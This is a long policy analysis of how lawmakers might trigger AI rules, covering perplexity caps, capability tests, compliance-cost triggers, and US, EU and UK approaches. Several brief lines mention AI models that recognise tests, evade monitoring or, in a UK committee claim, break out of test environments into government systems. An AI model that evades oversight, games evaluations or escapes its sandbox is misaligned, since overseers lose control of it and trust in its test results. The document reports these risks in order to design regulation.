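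A perplexity limit does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much this matters. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but o1 reached 142.5 on an index of overall ability and GPT-4o reached 127. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower index, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. A trigger set slightly below GPT-4's score could have missed most of the progress between them.

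Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 91. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.91 per token, while the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.70, which is inside Pachocki's danger window. Scoring every model per character on the same hidden text would fix this.

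Gaming is harder to fix. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the score got worse but the model didn't, with almost no downside. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks models are more likely to pick up unintended behaviour. Kaplan has a stake in the issue, because he works for a rival of OpenAI that would look closest to any per-token limit. But the comparisons between OpenAI's models do not depend on who made them.

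Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). On the central estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, which would put much more effort into other methods under a cap.

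Kaplan would keep perplexity and add measures of a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The added measures are closer to the actual dangers, but they are also capability tests, with the problems described above.

### When compliance becomes cheap

The last candidate measures the burden of a rule, not the danger it addresses. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes "automatability triggers", under which a legislature would pass a rule now that would take effect once AI could do most of the compliance work. Cullen O'Keefe generally favours more regulation of AI and Kevin Frazier less, which suggests that the idea could appeal to people on both sides.

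Their example is a ban on exporting, without permission, the files of models that would help a novice engineer a pathogen. Checking for this ability now takes expert labour, which a small company may be unable to afford. So the ban would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which

- wrongly flagged no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and missed no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones;
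- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every company on fair terms;
- produced a summary that a person could check.

The accuracy condition would be hard to meet. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a test misses under 1 per cent of dangerous models would require trying it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss, and nobody has that many. If the condition is read strictly, the trigger might never fire. The draft leaves it to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion" whether the condition is met, so a Secretary could accept weaker proof or decide that no proof is enough. Even a test that met the condition would raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If five of 1,000 models were dangerous, it would flag about five dangerous models and about ten harmless ones.

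O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the danger may arrive before the cheap test exists. They expect a law like this to encourage companies to build the test by guaranteeing a market for it. That is plausible for start-ups selling compliance software, but a developer that dislikes the rule has a reason not to help. Some duties, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before a release, can't be automated.

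A long-stop date, a fixed date on which a rule takes effect even if its trigger has not been met, would deal with much of this. The first proposal to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act included such dates. For a serious danger, the date should probably be close, because the cost of compliance is a poor guide to how long a government can safely wait.

### False alarms against missed alarms

| Trigger | When it can fire | Typical false alarm | Typical missed alarm |
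| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training starts | An unremarkable model that took a lot of compute | An efficient or distilled model |
| Capability tests | Before release, if the developer tests in time | A model that passes easy questions but can't do the real task | A model tested badly, or one that recognises the test |
| Incidents | After harm, or after a near miss if the law covers those | A surge in reports because use or monitoring increased | Slow, scattered harm, or harm the company never sees |
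| Perplexity | After pretraining | A model like GPT-4.5, with a good score and lesser abilities | A model like o1, improved by later training |
| Cost of compliance | When the tools are ready | A cheap rule against a danger that has not appeared | A danger that arrives before the tools |

Combining triggers changes the balance between missed dangerous models and false alarms. Suppose three triggers each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and fire for 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can trigger the rule, it misses only 3 per cent of dangerous models but covers 27 per cent of harmless ones. If all three must fire, the rule covers only 0.1 per cent of harmless models but misses 66 per cent of dangerous ones. New York's law takes the second approach by requiring both high compute and high cost.

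The better choice depends on what the rule requires. If the rule only requires a company to run more tests and report the results, a false alarm does little harm and any one trigger should be enough. If it stops a release, a regulator should look for several signs that agree, or one very reliable one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer false alarms to missed cases even for a rule that would restrict how much compute companies use to improve AI, because they expect companies to relabel their work to escape any narrow definition.

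### Who takes the reading

Companies take nearly all these measurements themselves. Outsiders can check compute most easily, because it leaves records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Testing capabilities and measuring perplexity require access to the model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out legislative principles from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, which include outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees.

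The EU has the most complete process for disputing whether a model should be covered. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it knows about it. California's law requires a state department to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the technology. That assessment may lead to a better threshold for later models, but it doesn't correct the misclassification of an individual model.

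A company has lawyers and a strong reason to object to a false alarm, but the people at risk from a missed alarm usually don't know that it happened. METR came closest to objecting on their behalf when it suggested that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's own warning threshold, and it could do so only because Anthropic had shown it a private report. An outside tester with a legal right to demand a new measurement would not depend on the company's goodwill.

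The law also has to specify whether the safeguards apply during an appeal. If they don't, a company gains time by appealing even when it expects to lose. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 during a six-month appeal, before the rule applied to anyone.

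## How have lawmakers dealt with missing evidence on AI?

Lawmakers have had to act on AI without a measure of its danger that everyone trusts. Since 2023, some have required companies to disclose more, while others have set conditions for acting later or relied on companies' promises. In June 2026, the US government restricted two models without publishing any test for when to do so.

### Disclosure in California and New York

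In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the two with seven other frameworks. Both laws require developers of the largest models to assess the risk of a catastrophe, take steps to reduce it, and publish a safety plan, from which they may redact commercial secrets. American bills generally set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

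| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Testing by outsiders | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | The same |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

SB 53 also makes large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are usually due every three months, though a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly summaries, so officials should get a fairly current picture.

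The public has received much less. Companies file these reports confidentially, and the office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. Johnson (2025), writing for the news site CalMatters, points out that readers won't learn which models were involved. A total alone also wouldn't show whether five incidents happened at one company or at five. The office could report the number of companies without naming them.

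Leading developers were publishing safety plans before these laws, so the duty to publish one may have changed little for them. The penalties are new, however. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Legislators dropped the provisions that would have produced the most independent evidence. The first version of RAISE and, for a time in 2025, SB 53 included a duty to hire outside evaluators, but neither final law does. Neither law would have required Anthropic to show METR its risk report. Illinois has approved S.B. 315, a bill that would make outside evaluation mandatory. If it takes effect, researchers will be able to compare what outside evaluators find under a mandate with what companies disclose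 voluntarily.

### Europe drops a trigger

The European Union set duties for AI first and then found that few companies or authorities were ready for them. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, though its parts apply from different dates. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Providers must check the quality of their data, keep records, arrange human oversight and make the systems robust. Companies were waiting for technical standards explaining how to do this, but the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the companies.

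The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) therefore proposed that the duties start a set time after the Commission decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. They would start by a fixed date even if the Commission never made that decision.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
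| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

This trigger measured how ready companies were to comply, so it would have given lawmakers no new information about how dangerous the systems were. The Commission also had a lot of control over the trigger, since its own guidelines could count towards readiness and it would decide when they were good enough.

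Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both preferred fixed dates. Both worried that companies would not know when the rules would start, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, and its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for the dates. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to standards and authorities being late, as the Commission had. It also directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

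Lawmakers adopted the proposal's long-stop dates, the latest possible start, and gave up the chance of an earlier one. This delayed protection for the listed uses by at most about ten months, and probably less, because the Commission could not have declared the standards ready on the first day.

The delay itself did more harm, because it postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and some of its effects are permanent. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Every month of delay therefore adds to the number of exempt systems. Hiring software may change often enough to lose its exemption quickly, but the AI in a lift might stay the same for years.

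The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Yet Parliament and the Council later chose a different option. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, and it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. That expectation is hard to accept, because the package includes a 16-month delay to duties meant partly to protect those rights.

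In the same law, legislators acted quickly on a harm they could already see. The law bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release, the ban applies from December 2026, about nine months after members of Parliament proposed it. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those words either. Lawmakers accepted that vagueness for a documented abuse, but treated missing standards as a reason to delay the high-risk duties.

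### Britain's five conditions

In 2024 the UK government came closer than most to stating when it would act. Its response to a consultation on AI regulation predicted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured". It would consider binding duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems only if

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
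- it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it was confident that new duties would greatly reduce the risks without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

These are sensible questions, but they don't amount to a rule for when to stop waiting and decide. The government set no date for answering them, named nobody to judge the answers, and did not say what evidence would show that voluntary measures were failing. Because all five conditions had to hold, doubt about any one was a reason to wait.

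The fourth condition was arguably close to being met already. The same document said that many British laws and regulators might be unable to deal with the risks from the most capable systems, and that the developers of those systems had the least clear legal responsibilities. It also warned that voluntary measures would become much harder to manage if more companies built such systems.

The Conservative government that wrote the conditions lost power that July, so its Labour successor was free to ignore them. Labour had promised in its manifesto binding regulation for the small number of companies building the most powerful models. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative plans, contained no AI bill. In September a government spokesperson said that Britain should not assume its existing framework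 would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law. These include no legal power to get access to models or stop a release, and no duty to report incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023, but only with the companies' cooperation. The committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It also says that AI agents have broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

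Even so, on 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, and that they plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to do so. International agreement was not one of the 2024 conditions, so this effectively adds a sixth, which other governments can block. There is a case for this requirement, since American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. But that supports shared limits on development more than it supports delaying a British duty to report incidents, which would be useful whatever other countries did.

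The British government has pursued some powers less visibly, proposing a new clause in October for a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, Britain could gather evidence without relying on companies' goodwill. This power would be stronger than those California and New York have given their officials.

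### Promises to the White House

The best evidence about voluntary measures comes from the commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 and 2024. Sixteen companies made eight promises, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the model files from theft and publishing reports on what the models can and can't do. They intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

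Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. They looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model files, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

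A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and seven of the eight promises did not oblige them to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop their own models, so they had few files to protect. The low score is therefore weak evidence that files were badly guarded, but much better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they were, more than a year after most of the companies had signed.

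The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because companies might have tested their models anyway. This makes voluntary schemes a weaker source of evidence for later legislation. To learn whether promises are enough, a government has to record what companies were doing before they signed, and almost none do.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, suit each company's business and let the public check the results. For example, they suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they have done about each commitment.

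The Trump administration obtained its own promises on 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

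These promises have dates, so they are easier to check than the 2023 ones. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they will have no common standard to apply. The audits would also add little to public evidence unless the companies or the government published the results. The accord is still voluntary.

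### Restricting two models without a published test

The same administration had shown in June that it could also act without anyone's agreement. Until then it had mostly opposed AI regulation. CSIS traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems on its own. White House officials considered requiring government review of models before release, and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe".

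The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. It asked for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

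The government used existing powers, so the restriction took almost no time to put in place. It was also easy to reverse, and it lasted 19 days, so the damage was limited if the government was wrong about the danger. In the hospital example, a rule that the regulator could repeal was better than waiting once delay did serious harm.

The hospital regulator repealed its rule because a pilot had found that it was safe to do so. For Mythos, the government had published no threshold beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed a test or what changed by 1 July. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model attacks software could help attackers. But the government could still publish which abilities would lead it to block a model, which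 safeguards would satisfy it, and how long a review should take. Without that guidance, other developers learned that the government might block a release but not how to avoid it.

California suspended Cruise almost as quickly, and its action was far more useful to the rest of the industry because the Department of Motor Vehicles gave its reasons. Rival companies could see that they would lose their permits if they hid part of a crash.

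### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

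The 60-to-90-day wait is aimed at AI that speeds up its own development, where each model could shorten the time available to study its successor. It is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic had adopted for itself. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 during the wait, so the delay would be noticeable but modest.

Whether the wait is long enough depends on what evaluators can learn in it. METR can measure a model's time horizon in about two weeks, well within the wait, but a fuller judgement takes longer. METR published its first review of Anthropic's August risk report 97 days after the date the report covered, and its second 16 days later. Under a 60- or 90-day wait, both would have come too late to affect whether the July models could help build the next ones. Evaluators working inside the company should be quicker because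 they would not have to wait for it to write a report, so the two parts of the proposal, the wait and the inside evaluators, depend on each other. The wait would be more useful if it lasted until the evaluators had answered a set list of questions, with a minimum of 60 days.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that companies shape regulation to benefit themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The charge is somewhat plausible for audits and risk assessments, which burden small developers more. It is less plausible for the wait, which would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, often Anthropic. Someone who suspects Amodei's motives can still check each provision by asking whom it would burden.

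Congress has so far spent much of its effort on whether to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. As a learning period, the ban would have been longer than the first one for commercial spaceflight, and it would have kept lawmakers from learning from new state laws. CSIS calls the states test beds, and the difference between Illinois and California on outside evaluation is a good example. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override state ones. That would spare companies the burden of following several sets of rules, but a federal law that copied only what the states have in common would leave out the provisions that most need a trial.

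Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both houses. Transformer judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

### Rules written to be revised

All these lawmakers expect to know more later, and some have tried to plan for that in the rules themselves. Adaptive regulation means rules that include a way to change them, such as a scheduled review, an expiry date, or a threshold that officials can update without a new law. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends it as the default for emerging technologies because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing.

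The paper describes two further features of new technologies that reviews alone may not handle. First, the outcome could be extreme, whether good or bad. A regulator that revises its rules after each surprise will be too late if the first surprise is a catastrophe, so the paper recommends specifying the extremes first and using scenarios to plan for them. Second, people react to rules, for instance by stopping training just below a compute threshold. The paper therefore recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it, which is similar to Kapoor and colleagues' recommendation of resilience.

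Adaptive regulation works only if the reviews happen. Since 1977, American air-quality law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main pollution standards every five years. After revising its ozone standard in 1997, the agency took almost 11 years to finish the next review and more than seven to finish the one after that. The old standard stayed in force in the meantime, so the harm from the delay fell on the people breathing the air. Reviews with a deadline but no consequence for missing it tend to run late, as England's scooter trials did.

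The AI laws have barely been tested. California's review of its definition of a frontier model is due on 1 January 2027. The AI Act requires the EU to keep its list of banned practices under review, and lawmakers added the ban on sexual images within about two years of the Act coming into force. That is a good sign that the EU can update the law. But the change took a new regulation and a highly visible scandal, and an outdated compute threshold attracts much less attention.

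Companies' main objection is that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. CADE Project's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the Commission's trigger a "moving target" for businesses, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrote that it left them in limbo. But the uncertainty was limited, because companies would have had at least six months' notice, or a year for products, and they knew the latest date the rules could start. For the listed uses, the start could have fallen anywhere within a range of about ten months.

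The fixed dates were not much more reliable. Since 2024 the law had required companies to be ready by 2 August 2026. The postponement appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to ERTICO, a transport technology partnership, and took effect three days later. Companies that had bet on a delay saved money that those preparing on time had already spent on compliance. If lawmakers postpone the new dates too, companies will have even less reason to prepare for the next ones.
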